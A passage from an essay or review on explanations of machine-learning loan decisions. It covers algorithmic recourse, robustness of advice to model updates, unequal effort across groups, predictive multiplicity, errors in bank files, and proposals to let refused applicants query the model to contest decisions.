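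Researchers have good reasons to use invented cases. People tend to call a decision fairer when it goes in their favour, and Yurrita and colleagues used a fictional applicant partly to reduce this effect. Refusing people real loans for an experiment would also be wrong. Random assignment to different explanations makes it fairly certain that the explanations caused the differences in ratings. There is therefore solid evidence that readers of invented cases feel better informed when a refusal comes with an explanation, and the same is probably true of many real applicants.

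It is harder to say how much better informed a real applicant would feel. Unlike readers of Kim's story, real applicants know their own finances, so they could spot a debt listed as 12,000 that should be 2,000. They also have a strong reason to read the letter closely. But someone who has just lost the chance to buy a home may be too upset to study a list of weights, or may reject a correct explanation because they cannot accept the result. Invented cases don't show which reaction is more common.

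A bank could test whether explanations help rejected applicants understand its model's decisions, and it would not have to refuse anyone a loan for the study. It already sends letters to the people it turns down, and could randomly assign them different accurate explanations. A few weeks later, it could ask those who agreed to take part whether particular changes to their application would have led to a loan, and compare their answers with the model's outputs for the changed applications.

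## Whether explanations show people how to change the outcome

An applicant who understands why the bank refused a loan may still not know what to do about it. A counterfactual explanation describes an application that would have succeeded, but not the steps the applicant could take to qualify. Recourse requires a change that the applicant can make and that leads to a loan when they reapply.

The model with three conditions shows how a true statement can be bad advice. Suppose the bank tells the refused applicant that it would have lent to someone with an income of at least 35,000 and two years in the job. The applicant moves to a job that pays 36,000 and reapplies. Their income is now high enough, but the move restarted their time in the job, so they score 0.4 and the bank refuses again.

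| What the applicant does | Income | Debts | Time in job | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| takes a better-paid job and reapplies at once | 36,000 | 12,000 | none | 0.4 | refused |
| takes that job and uses the extra pay to cut debts first | 36,000 | 9,500 | six months | 0.8 | approved |
| stays another year and gets a raise | 35,000 | 12,000 | two years | 0.5 | approved |
| stays another year and cuts debts, with no raise | 30,000 | 9,500 | two years | 0.4 | refused |

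Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, make the same point with income and length of employment. An explanation treats these as separate features, but every way of earning more affects both. Changing jobs resets length of employment to zero. Waiting for a raise increases it, so a smaller raise than the explanation mentions may be enough. The applicant can also be turned down because of a feature the bank doesn't mention. Someone told only about income and debts may not know that length of employment counts.

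### Which changes a person can make

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering features that they can act on. They search for the cheapest such change:

minimise cost(a; x) subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

Here x is the application, a is a change to it, and A(x) is the set of changes this person can make. The model's decision is f, where +1 means a loan. People can't choose to change their age, so A(x) contains no changes to it. Some features can change in only one direction, such as education, since a person can gain a doctorate but not lose one.

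The search returns either the easiest change or a proof that no permitted change would work. An ordinary counterfactual search cannot provide that proof, because it may miss a change that would work. If the bank's short scorecard required 35 points instead of 25, repaying all 12,000 would raise the refused applicant's score only from 20 to 32. An applicant who could neither earn more nor wait would have no recourse, even though they could read the whole model. The search can provide the proof only for linear models, which include scorecards and logistic regression.

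Ustun and colleagues tried the method on a dataset of 30,000 credit card customers. Some of their models left some people with no recourse because the models relied on whether a person had ever defaulted. A developer could instead use whether the person had defaulted recently, which can change with time. Models with nearly the same accuracy differed considerably in how many people had recourse and how much those people had to change, so a bank that compares models only on accuracy could leave people without recourse and not notice.

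The method gives sensible suggestions only if its list of permitted changes is sensible. In another dataset, the suggestions for a typical 28-year-old included raising the share of available credit in use from 35.89 to 36.63 percent and reducing the number of past late payments from one to zero. Nobody can undo a late payment, though a lender may stop counting it after a while.

### Why attributions cannot always point the way

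An applicant could use an attribution as advice if its signs showed which way to move each feature. Hidde Fokkema, Rianne de Heide and Tim van Erven proved in 2023 that no attribution method can do this for every model and also be robust, meaning that the attribution changes continuously as the application changes.

The loan amount illustrates the conflict. Suppose a bank approves requests of up to 10,000 or at least 20,000 but refuses everything in between, and applicants are willing to change their request by up to 6,000. Someone who asks for 11,000 needs a negative number, meaning "ask for less", while someone who asks for 19,000 needs a positive one. If the number changes gradually between 11,000 and 19,000, it must be zero for some amount in that range. An applicant who asks for that amount gets no guidance, although changing the request by at most 5,000 in the right direction would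 get them a loan.

The theorem proves only that such models exist. On the scorecard, less debt always helps, so an attribution can be robust and point the right way for everyone. In the example, the bank could also avoid the problem by giving two counterfactuals, one for each direction.

### From changed features to actions

Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual can be stated without causal knowledge, because it describes only what the model would do with a different input. That is enough to describe a past decision. To advise an applicant, the bank must also predict what will happen in the applicant's life, which requires knowing how one feature affects another.

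Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, therefore replace the nearest counterfactual with the cheapest intervention, an action whose further effects they include in the calculation. In their example, a bank lends if salary plus five times the account balance reaches 225,000 dollars. An applicant with a salary of 75,000 and a balance of 25,000 reaches only 200,000. A counterfactual explanation would suggest a salary of 100,000 or a balance of 30,000. But suppose that people save 30 percent of what they earn:

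balance = 0.3 × salary + U

U stands for everything else that affects this person's balance. The current figures give U = 25,000 − 22,500 = 2,500. Raising the salary to 85,000 gives a new balance of 25,500 + 2,500 = 28,000. The total is then 85,000 + 140,000 = 225,000, so a raise of 10,000 is enough, rather than the 25,000 specified in the counterfactual.

Advice that ignores such effects can also fail. Karimi and colleagues prove that changing the features named in a counterfactual generally produces the application it describes only if those features do not influence any others. Otherwise, the applicant would also have to keep those other features from changing, which may be difficult or impossible.

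In a test on German credit data, ordinary counterfactual methods suggested actions to 50 people who had been refused credit. Those actions took on average 39 percent more effort than the least demanding interventions when the model was a logistic regression, and 65 percent more when it was a decision tree. One 32-year-old man was told to wait six years, when the intervention was to wait one year and borrow 800 dollars less. These figures depend on a causal diagram that the researchers assumed and on how they measured effort. They left for later work actions that change several things at once, such as taking a better-paid job, which can affect both income and length of employment.

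### What the bank would have to know

A causal diagram shows which features affect which others, and an expert can often draw one. The equations that describe these effects are much harder to find. In *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove that without the true equations, nobody can in general guarantee that a recommended change will lead to the desired decision, however much data they have, unless the changed features affect no others.

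Data about groups may not show how a change would affect one person, which is what advice has to predict. Suppose half of all people have low debts, whether or not they get a raise. Raises might never affect anyone's debts, or they might lead everyone with high debts to pay them off and everyone with low debts to borrow more. Even a perfect experiment couldn't distinguish these cases, because half of people would have low debts in both. But the refused applicant, who has high debts now, would score 0.4 after a raise in the first case and 0.8 in the second.

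Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues respond by giving up certainty. One of their methods averages over many plausible sets of equations, and another uses the average effect of an action on people similar to the applicant. Both require the expected score to clear a threshold:

E[score] ≥ 0.5 + γ × SD[score]

SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how uncertain the score is, and γ sets how cautious the advice should be. If higher pay leads 70 percent of similar people to bring their debts below 10,000, the expected score is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68. With γ at zero, the advice passes easily, although three in ten people who followed it would be refused again, a risk an applicant would want to know about before deciding whether to change jobs. With γ at 1, the threshold is about 0.683 and the advice just fails.

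The equations may also be wrong because something outside the data, such as a supportive family, affects both income and debts. For features with a limited number of values, *Algorithmic Recourse in Partially and Fully Confounded Settings Through Bounding Counterfactual Effects* (von Kügelgen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) shows how to allow for such hidden causes by calculating a range for the expected effect of an action. If the bottom of the range is above the threshold, the action works on average. The method still requires someone to supply the causal diagram.

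### Costs and the rest of a person's life

Which change is easiest depends on how difficulty is measured. Counterfactual methods usually base their measure on how much each feature varies among the bank's customers, but Barocas and colleagues object that this variation does not measure the effort a person would need to make. Suppose an applicant could qualify through either a higher income or more time in the same job. Working hard for half a year to get a raise makes little sense if staying in the job for another six months would be enough. However, someone who needs the money now and already has an offer of a better-paid job would take that job instead.

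Advice about one decision can also conflict with the rest of a person's life. An applicant might turn down a job with better health insurance because a bank recommended staying in their current one. To avoid this, the bank would have to know about the applicant's health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because advice meant to give people more control over their lives would require the bank to pry into them.

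Banks decide what interest rate to charge as well as whether to lend. The changes that would get someone an expensive loan may differ from those that would get them a cheap one, and the applicant may not realise that the advice applies only to the expensive one. The bank chooses which rate to give advice about, and could choose the most profitable.

### When the model or the world changes

Most recourse methods assume that the model stays the same while the applicant follows the advice, but banks update their models regularly. Suppose the bank increases its threshold from 0.50 to 0.55 while the applicant is waiting for a pay raise. The plan to stay another year now fails because it leads to a score of exactly 0.50. The plan to change jobs and cut debts still works, with a score of 0.80.

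*Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (2020) proves that, in general, the less effort a recommendation requires of the applicant, the more likely a model update is to invalidate it, because the easiest change takes the applicant only just past the decision boundary. In its experiments, updates could invalidate advice when the new data came from a later period or a different place, or only corrected errors in the old data. According to *Coverage-Validity-Aware Algorithmic Recourse* (2023), advice may fail even if the developer retrains the model on the same data from a different random start, or leaves out a single record, so an applicant could spend a year following the advice and still be rejected.

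Several methods try to keep advice from failing when the model changes. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) introduced ROAR, which looks for changes an applicant could make that would still work if the model shifted. This helps with modest updates, but the applicant may have to do more than the current model requires.

Advice can stop working even if the bank never changes the model. If an applicant reduces their debts to 9,900, interest may push them back over 10,000 before they reapply. De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, kept the model fixed and simulated applicants whose circumstances follow a trend. The stronger the trend, the more often recommendations failed, including those from methods designed to be robust. Their own method does better because it forecasts the trend, but it depends on a good forecast.

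*Setting the Right Expectations* (2023) examines recourse over time when people compete for a scarce resource. If a bank can fund only 100 loans and lends to the highest scorers, an applicant may do everything the bank suggested and still lose out to others who did the same. The paper also describes earlier work by Ferrario and Loi on "unfortunate counterfactual events", in which a model update invalidates advice someone has already received.

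A legal guarantee would protect applicants better than a forecast. According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues proposed that the law treat a counterfactual as a promise. An applicant who made the recommended changes would get the loan even if the model had since changed. The bank would bear the risk and would probably want a time limit. That limit would at least tell applicants how long they could rely on the advice.

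### Advice that changes the score but not repayment

A bank can afford such a promise only if people who follow its advice become more likely to repay. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh note that researchers use "recourse" to mean different things, including changing the features, acting in the world, and changing the outcome that the model predicts. They attribute the last sense to Gunnar König and colleagues, whose 2023 paper distinguished acceptance (a better decision) from improvement (a better underlying situation).

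Ustun and colleagues applied their method to German credit data, and one of the resulting suggestions was to get a telephone, along with other changes such as borrowing less. Telephone owners in the data may have repaid more often because they had steadier lives. If so, someone who gets a telephone just to get approved is no more likely to repay, and may end up with a debt they cannot repay. König and colleagues argue that such advice amounts to recommending that people game the model. They propose recommending only actions that improve the real outcome, and designing the model so that its predictions reflect the improvement. Both steps require correct knowledge of what causes the outcome.

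Such advice can also stop working once many people follow it. If hundreds of refused applicants get telephones, owning one no longer indicates a steady life, and a retrained model will stop favouring applicants who have one. König and a different group of co-authors found in a 2025 paper that this may happen when the recommended actions change, or depend on, features that do not cause the outcome. They therefore advise against standard counterfactual methods. An applicant who reduces their debts is safer, provided that lower debts make repayment easier, because the pattern the model learned then still holds.

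### What people accept as feasible

Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, tested whether people prefer the changes that algorithms consider smallest. In a pilot study, 20 online workers imagined refused loan applications and chose between two ways of reversing each decision. They picked the smaller change by the standard measure only 64 percent of the time. The researchers then interviewed 41 people twice. From each person's choices in the first session they estimated personal weights w, and measured the distance from the application x to the altered one x′ as

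distance = Σ wᵢ · |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| / rangeᵢ

where a large weight means that the person finds feature i hard to change. In the second session, people chose the option that was closer by their own weights 80.2 percent of the time.

Participants also rejected any suggestion that went beyond certain limits. One said they could not realistically raise their income by more than 20 percent without changing jobs. The refused applicant needs a rise of about 17 percent, which is close to that limit, and changing jobs would spoil their application. Whether the suggested figures were round or exact made no difference.

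A model that combined the limits with the personal weights predicted 27 of 32 further choices, but the researchers had built it from the same interviews. They recruited participants partly through student mailing lists. Nobody had to act on a choice, and saying they would earn 5,000 more may be easier for people than doing it.

In *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, Beretta (2026) proposes letting applicants judge for themselves how much effort a change would take. Beretta's tool has no built-in list of feasible changes, so people alter the features themselves and see the results. This avoids guessing at their preferences, but applicants still have to foresee that a new job will affect more than their income.

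No published field study seems to have followed people who were refused, acted on such advice and then reapplied. The evidence on whether recourse works therefore comes from simulations and proofs, while studies of what people want have asked them to imagine being refused. A lender could learn a great deal from its own records by comparing the advice it sent with later applications from the same people.

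### Unequal effort

Even good advice can be harder for some groups to follow than for others. Ustun and colleagues trained one credit model on people of all ages and another without anyone under 35, then adjusted both to approve the same share of applicants. They measured effort as the largest percentile shift a person would have to make on any feature to be approved. The median young adult had to shift by at least 14 percentiles under the first model and 66 under the second. Comparing overall approval rates would not have revealed this difference.

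In *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026) found in real mortgage data that refused women needed more effort than refused men to get a loan, even when the model passed standard fairness tests. The refused women may have been riskier borrowers on average, so this does not prove that the model was unfair. Ustun and colleagues partly addressed this problem by comparing men and women with the same outcome and similar predicted risk. The effort required could still differ between them, even though the model did not use gender.

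A bank can reduce the gap when it trains the model. Fang and colleagues added a penalty for unequal effort, which cut the gap by more than half with modest changes to the predictions. A version that accounted for causal effects cut it by over 90 percent, but expected losses rose and the predictions changed more. The bank's risk-adjusted return fell in both versions but stayed positive.

These comparisons assume that everyone can change the same features. Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, dropped that assumption in a simulation with four changeable features: income, savings, loan amount and loan length. They accepted only recommendations that led to a realistic combination of features.

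| Features a person can change | Share with successful advice |
|---|---|
| all four | 95.9% |
| three | 79.6% |
| two | 53.9% |
| one | 22.0% |

Someone who cares for a relative and cannot work longer hours may be near the bottom of this table, while almost everyone appears to have recourse in the bank's own figures. Budde and colleagues also simulated white and non-white applicants, with race affecting only which features they could change, and found gaps between the groups in how hard it was to change the outcome. Because the researchers built in this difference, the result isn't evidence of a real gap, but it does show that auditors would miss one if they assumed everyone had the same options.

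### A basis for planning or a shift of blame

As Huang and Grote explain, Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Mark Alfano defend recourse by arguing that people can plan their lives only if society is regular and understandable enough, and if they can get bad decisions corrected. Someone who hopes to buy a home in three years needs to know now whether a new job would help. Emily Sullivan and Philippe Verreault-Julien defend recourse using the capability approach, which judges a society by the real options people have. On this view, a bank should offer several routes to a loan that differ in time and cost.

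Both arguments support recourse only as far as the advice is reliable. If an applicant turns down a better job to qualify for a loan, and the bank refuses them again because it has retrained its model, they would have planned better without the advice.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh object that recourse places responsibility on the person refused. They imagine a fire that spreads quickly through a block of flats because the landlord broke safety rules by using flammable materials. The landlord could truthfully tell the tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had kept furniture and books away from the walls and installed several fountains. The tenants could follow this advice in their next flat, but it hides the landlord's fault. Advice to a refused applicant similarly rests on the assumption that the model is fair. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh argue that where refusals reflect a wider injustice,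 any explanation that concerns only the individual may misplace the responsibility. Budde and colleagues add that people who cannot follow the advice may be blamed for their next refusal too.

The comparison with the fire is persuasive when the bank has done something wrong, such as refusing someone because of a mistake in its records. It is weaker when the applicant could not have repaid the loan, since advice on reducing debts then doesn't hide anyone's fault. But the applicant cannot tell from the advice which situation they are in. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh conclude that explanations should aim first at understanding. A bank could do this and still offer advice by stating the main reasons for the refusal, including those the applicant cannot change, and listing possible changes separately.

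For some applicants, that list would be empty. If the bank can prove that no change within their reach would be enough, telling them so lets them stop preparing for a second application and try another lender, though it does not give them recourse.

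## Whether explanations help people show that a decision was wrong

Advice about recourse does little for people who would have repaid the loan, because it assumes that the bank was right to refuse them. Applicants who contest a refusal presume instead that the bank made an error. Huang and Grote point out that this sets them against the bank, which could lose trust or face a legal claim if they find an error.

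Huang and Grote separate the evidence the applicant needs to start a review from the evidence needed to reverse the decision. To start a review, the applicant has to show a serious possibility of error, for example with a payslip that contradicts the bank's file. To get the refusal reversed, the applicant has to show that it was wrong, for example because the model approves the application once the bank has corrected the file. Huang and Grote use the lower standard in their definition of contestability. Freiesleben and colleagues ask the harder question of what should make a bank reverse its decision.

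### What a surprising explanation proves

Freiesleben and colleagues judge a refusal by the bank's own aim of lending to people who will repay, and by its threshold t. Let y be 1 if this applicant would repay and 0 if not, and let q(x) be the true share of people with features x who repay. The bank knows neither y nor q(x). It has only the model's estimate, which is based on figures on file that may contain mistakes. A refusal can therefore be wrong because this applicant would repay (y = 1), or because the share of people with the same features who repay is above the threshold (q(x) > t).

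The table lists what an applicant might be able to show, starting with the strongest ground for a reversal.

| What the applicant shows | Name in the paper | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|---|
| They would repay (y = 1) | normative contestability | facts the model left out |
| Their true features justify a loan (q(x) > t) | epistemic contestability | wrong data, or disagreement among equally good models |
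| The model decides wrongly about someone similar | somewhere contestability | a counterfactual or anchor that conflicts with a sound intuition |
| The model's estimate is wrong for someone similar | somewhere inaccuracy | a LIME explanation that conflicts with a sound intuition |

Freiesleben and colleagues find that a conflict between an explanation and common sense proves very little about the refusal, even assuming the applicant's intuition is correct. The hope that explanations would help people contest decisions rests largely on the last two rows, because such a conflict seems to show that the model made a mistake.

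Their main example comes from German credit data. A decision tree refused someone who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. Asking for 38 more should not make anyone a safer borrower, so at least one of the two decisions must be wrong. The mistake may be the refusal, but it may equally be the approval of the larger loan, which would have worked in the applicant's favour. The researchers picked this case because its counterfactual was the closest of any refused applicant's. The tree was also right in only 68 percent of test cases, while lending to everybody would have been right in 70 percent. The example therefore shows what a conflict proves, but it is weak evidence of how often a real lender's model produces one.

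A LIME explanation proves even less, because it can reveal an error in the model's estimate without revealing a wrong decision. Suppose the true chance of repayment rises with savings, but the model's estimate falls as savings rise. An applicant whose true chance is 0.6 gets an estimate of 0.8, and LIME correctly reports that more savings would lower that estimate. The model is wrong about savings, but if the threshold for a loan is 0.5, both figures lead to a loan. The same may be true of everyone with similar savings. Even to show that the model is wrong about savings, LIME's weighted sum must fit the model closely.

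The argument is less convincing for anchors. Here the intuition is that certain facts, such as ample savings, should be enough for a loan, while the anchor shows that the model refuses people for some other reason. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that this too proves only an error nearby, but the person in their counterexample does not satisfy the intuitive rule. An applicant who satisfied a rule that really is sufficient would be entitled to the loan, and could say so without the anchor. Such rules are hard to find, because large debts or an unstable work history can outweigh even a very high salary, which many people would think is enough.

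Most models make some mistakes, so a bank can admit that its model makes one in cases similar to the applicant's and still stand by its refusal. A conflict with common sense may be a reason to look at the decision more closely, but reversing it requires a different kind of evidence.

### When equally good models disagree

One such kind is predictive multiplicity, which occurs when equally accurate models give different answers about the same person. Suppose the bank trains 100 models on the same loan records in the same way, varying only choices such as the random starting point, and all of them perform about equally well. Of these, 35 would lend to the applicant and 65 would not. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the smaller share is an estimate of the lowest possible chance of error:

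chance of error ≥ min(0.35, 0.65) = 0.35

Of the 100 models, 65 refuse the applicant a loan and 35 approve it. If the applicant's features justify a loan, the 65 refusals are wrong, and if they justify a refusal, the 35 approvals are wrong, so at least 35 models give this applicant the wrong decision.

The result assumes that the figures in the file are correct, that the bank draws the 100 models at random without regard to this applicant, and that the bank's own model is another such draw, so the bank has no good reason to consider it better than the rest. Because 100 models is a small sample, the true share that would approve the applicant could easily be anywhere from about 0.26 to 0.44.

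The 35 percent bound describes a model drawn at random, before anyone knows its answer, so it is not the chance that this refusal was wrong. The bank's model has already refused, and whether it was wrong depends on whether the applicant's features justify a loan, which the vote of 35 to 65 does not settle. A bank could also reply that most of the models agreed with it. Freiesleben and colleagues count predictive multiplicity as one kind of evidence that can warrant a reversal. It seems a strong reason for a person to review the application, but a weaker reason to grant the loan.

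Agreement among the models would not show that the refusal was right. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) stresses that multiplicity measures consistency, not correctness. If all 100 models refused, the bound would be zero, but the models could all have learned the same mistake from the same records.

How much models disagree varies from case to case. For *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024), researchers trained 1,000 models on German credit data, changing only the random seed. Six of them met stricter requirements for accuracy and fairness between groups. For many of the 200 people in the test data, the outcome still depended heavily on which of the six a lender used.

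Singh and Castillo's *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) found less disagreement between models in data from prisons in Catalonia, where staff have used a risk assessment tool called RisCanvi since 2009. They built 78 scoring models of similar accuracy and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. All 78 gave the same prediction for nearly 70 percent of these people, and two models picked at random gave the same prediction 91 percent of the time, even though the models weighted the same features quite differently. Most of the disagreement concerned people whose scores were close to the threshold. Singh and Castillo required that progress in prison never raise anyone's risk score, and they looked for models with similar error rates across groups. Both conditions may have made the models more alike, so a bank that imposes neither might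 see more disagreement.

Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest risk score that any of the models assigns. They call this a "built-in appeal" because people get the benefit of the doubt without having to discover that another model would have treated them better. The policy correctly classified 71.2 percent of the people in the test, compared with an average of 64.6 percent for single models made without the search for fairer ones. But it missed 31.1 percent of those who went on to reoffend, compared with 17 percent for the single models. They defend the policy by arguing that because these assessments lead to punishment, doubt should favour the person who would be punished. A lender that followed the same rule would approve anyone whom at least one of its 100 models approved. Some of those people would default, which would harm both them and the bank.

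### Errors in the bank's file

The clearest case for a reversal is a refusal that depends on wrong information. Suppose the bank's file on the refused applicant omits a second job that pays 6,000 a year and still lists a loan of 3,000 that the applicant has repaid. The model with three conditions gives these results:

| Version of the file | Income | Debts | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
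| as the bank recorded it | 30,000 | 12,000 | 0.2 | refused |
| second job added | 36,000 | 12,000 | 0.4 | refused |
| repaid loan removed | 30,000 | 9,000 | 0.3 | refused |
| both errors corrected | 36,000 | 9,000 | 0.8 | approved |

An applicant who notices only one of the errors can prove it, have the bank rerun the model, and still be refused. They might reasonably conclude that the error made no difference.

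Whether an explanation reveals the errors depends largely on which explanation the applicant happens to get. The anchor "income below 35,000" and the counterfactual about a higher income and two years in the job would both alert the applicant to the missing job but not to the repaid loan. Only the other counterfactual would point to both errors, because the applicant already has an income of at least 35,000 and debts below 10,000. Huang and Grote make the same point with Aisha, an invented mortgage applicant whose bank has the wrong ratio of debt to income. A counterfactual about that ratio would expose the mistake, but nothing ensures that the bank will send her that one. They recommend that the bank show people its record of them and ask whether it is correct.

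Freiesleben and colleagues would also let applicants run the model on corrected figures. If the applicant proves that the true figures are 36,000 and 9,000, and the model approves the loan with those figures, the bank can uphold the refusal only by doubting its own model. This puts the applicant in a much stronger position than a conflict with common sense does.

Errors like these are common enough to matter. In 2012 the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, found that one in five consumers had an error that a credit reporting agency corrected after a dispute, on at least one of their three main credit reports. According to the law firm Hunton, 26 percent of the study's 1,001 volunteers identified an error that might affect their credit score, but only 5 percent had errors that could lead to worse terms for loans or insurance. The FTC had the company behind the FICO score recalculate people's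 scores, and compared their reports from before and after the disputes.

A researcher helped these volunteers read their reports, and a refused applicant usually has no such help. The figures are also more than a decade old and cover only credit reports. A bank's file can contain other mistakes, made by the bank or the applicant.

### Facts the model leaves out

A model can have correct data and still misjudge someone because it lacks a relevant fact. The refused applicant has been in their job for one year, which lowers their score. They may have a contract that guarantees the job for another ten years, but the model has no feature for that. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a fact overruling evidence if considering it would change the decision. Their own example is a student accused of cheating on an essay who produces early drafts and a version history.

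They support this with the philosophical principle that people should base their beliefs on all available evidence, and with a proof that more evidence cannot increase the expected number of wrong decisions if the bank makes the best possible use of it. The proof works for a threshold of 0.5. A bank with a threshold of 0.9 in effect treats a default as nine times as bad as turning away a good borrower. For that bank, more evidence could increase the expected number of mistakes, though not the expected total when each default counts as nine mistakes.

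In practice, the bank has no model that includes the new fact, so it can't calculate what the contract is worth. The applicant has to persuade someone at the bank that the fact raises their chance of repaying by enough. Some people who would repay, such as someone about to win the lottery, will have no such fact to offer.

An explanation can help by showing the applicant which fact to look for. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue for Yaojun, who is vegan. The counterfactual explanation is that he would not have been at high risk if he ate meat. Vegan diets often contain little iron, so linking them to fatigue makes sense for most people. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder, and has to avoid too much iron. Once he knows the model made this link, he can explain why it does not fit him. To do so, he has to know a good deal about nutrition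 and his illness, just as an applicant would need to know something about credit risk.

### Features nobody can change

Besides arguing that they would repay, an applicant might object that the bank had no right to consider a certain feature, however well it predicts repayment. Freiesleben and colleagues set such objections aside, but counterfactual explanations are most useful for making them. "If you had been white, you would have got an interview" is a statement about the model, so if it is true, the person does not need to prove anything about their future performance. Huang and Grote think this explanation alone may be enough to demand that the employer revoke its decision.

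Kyle Behm's case was harder. Behm had bipolar disorder and applied for low-skilled service jobs with employers that used a personality test to screen applicants. The resulting lawsuit alleged that the test led to the rejection of people with certain mental health conditions. It had little basis unless Behm would have got an interview with a better test result. Even if that counterfactual was true, Behm still had to show that the illness caused the low score and had no bearing on the work. Reports from earlier jobs supported the second point, but another applicant with the same score and the same counterfactual might have had no such reports.

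Counterfactuals that reveal discrimination usually concern features people can't easily change, such as race, sex or age. Searches for recourse exclude these features by design. Huang and Grote add that the relevant counterfactual need not be the nearest one, or the one that gives the main reason for the decision. Someone who would have got the job with another year's experience, and would also have got it if they were white, can object to the role of race even if experience counted for more.

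To rule out discrimination, it is not enough to change one feature at a time. A model might reject a black woman, reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, and accept her if both were. With n features that the decision maker should not use, each of which can be changed or left alone, the number of combinations to check is

2ⁿ − 1

A complete set of checks requires 3 checks for two features with two possible values each, 31 for five such features and 1,023 for ten. Features with more possible values, such as age, need more checks. Even a complete set can miss discrimination through other features, since changing an applicant's race in the file leaves their postcode the same.

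### Letting people query the model

Because no single counterfactual suits everyone, Huang and Grote propose that affected people choose their own. Each person could query the model a limited number of times with altered versions of their application. The decision maker would then have less control over which facts are revealed, and people could use what they know about their own lives when choosing what to change. Behm, for example, could have tested the personality score and race separately.

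People may still not know what to test. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with headaches who can't tell which recent change in their life is relevant until a doctor asks the right questions. They suggest that case workers with legal and statistical knowledge could help people choose their queries, and that decision makers could publish short summaries of the features their model relies on most.

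Stewart (2026) sets out a more detailed version in *Beyond Explanation*. A person would have 30 days after an adverse decision to request access and could then make 50 queries. The decision maker would have to keep the version of the model that made the decision. A standard set of 10 to 15 queries would cover the usual protected characteristics, and the person could use the rest to test their own suspicions. In an invented example, a 58-year-old job applicant scores 0.42 when the threshold is 0.60. Changing the graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference but would not automatically have to reverse the decision.

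Fifty queries are enough to check every combination of five yes-or-no features but not of six. That is still far more than the two or three counterfactuals in a letter.

### Gaming, privacy and cost

Letting people query a model makes it easier to game. In the model with three conditions, seven queries would reveal the bank's whole decision rule. Fifty queries to a larger model would reveal much less. Stewart would allow only licensed representatives to test systems that detect fraud. Huang and Grote worry that people who are already well off would be best able to exploit what they learn, which could increase inequality. Stewart also warns that a company might program its model to behave better during tests, as in emissions fraud, and suggests that regulators run unannounced tests of their own.

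Queries also put privacy at risk, because someone who can make enough of them may be able to reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information from its answers. Methods that protect against this work only if the number of queries is limited. Any limit makes an honest applicant less likely to find the error, so Huang and Grote would set the limit according to how much is at stake.

Freiesleben and colleagues concede that their proposals would be expensive. The bank would have to train many equally good models, open its model to queries and read the evidence applicants send in. They reply that if a decision maker can't afford to support challenges, it may be wrong to automate the decision. Stewart expects the cost to be modest because few people would use the right. The 200 million Americans who use credit file about 8 million disputes a year about their credit reports, a rate of about 4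 percent, and each dispute costs roughly 5 to 10 dollars to handle.

That estimate may already be too low. The CFPB received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2024, according to Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026). About 88 percent concerned credit or consumer reporting. According to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge*, the agency attributes part of the increase to AI tools that act for consumers and to businesses that dispute accurate information to raise people's scores. The National Consumer Law Center's *Comments re changes to CFPB complaint intake form* (2026) reject the claim that credit repair firms explain the volume, citing the CFPB's 2024 finding that only about 3 percent of credit reporting complaints might have come from an unauthorised third party. That finding predates most of the surge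 and does not cover people who use AI tools themselves. The number of complaints is therefore a poor measure of the number of errors, but it shows that challenges can multiply quickly once they become easy to make.

### How challenges fare

An explanation can help only if people act on it, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. *Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025) notes that explanations did not lead participants in the experiment about Kim, the fictional loan applicant, to question the decision process. In another study the paper describes, counterfactual explanations did lead participants to question the process, because they exposed inconsistencies in the system.

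Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. Challengers won 101 of the 109 resolved cases (93 percent) in which they had obtained evidence about how the system behaved, and 1 of the 11 in which they had not. The quality of the explanation made no visible difference. Among challengers with evidence, those who had received a detailed explanation and those who had received none both won 94 percent of the time. All four challengers with a detailed explanation but no evidence lost.

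These figures can't show that access to evidence causes people to win. Lawyers tend to turn down cases they cannot prove, and a strong case may lead a judge to order disclosure. Stewart also coded all the cases alone, and counted borderline cases as having partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims about the system, so the measure of access partly reflects the strength of the case. Stewart acknowledges most of these problems and presents the pattern as a diagnosis. The pattern fits Freiesleben and colleagues' argument that explanations alone are weak grounds for a reversal, but it is not a good reason to expect a 93 percent success rate if everyone had access.

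Few people go to court over a refused loan. Disputes about credit reports suggest how ordinary challenges fare, and success seems to depend heavily on who supervises the credit reporting agencies. ProPublica found that by October 2025, TransUnion was resolving complaints in the customer's favour about half as often as before, and Experian's rate had also fallen sharply. ProPublica links the change to the weakening of the CFPB, though a rise in unfounded complaints could have contributed. The CFPB (2025) explains that relief usually means a change to the credit report. Even a successful complaint therefore does not oblige a bank to reconsider a loan it has refused. No comparable figures seem to exist for appeals to banks against a model's decision.

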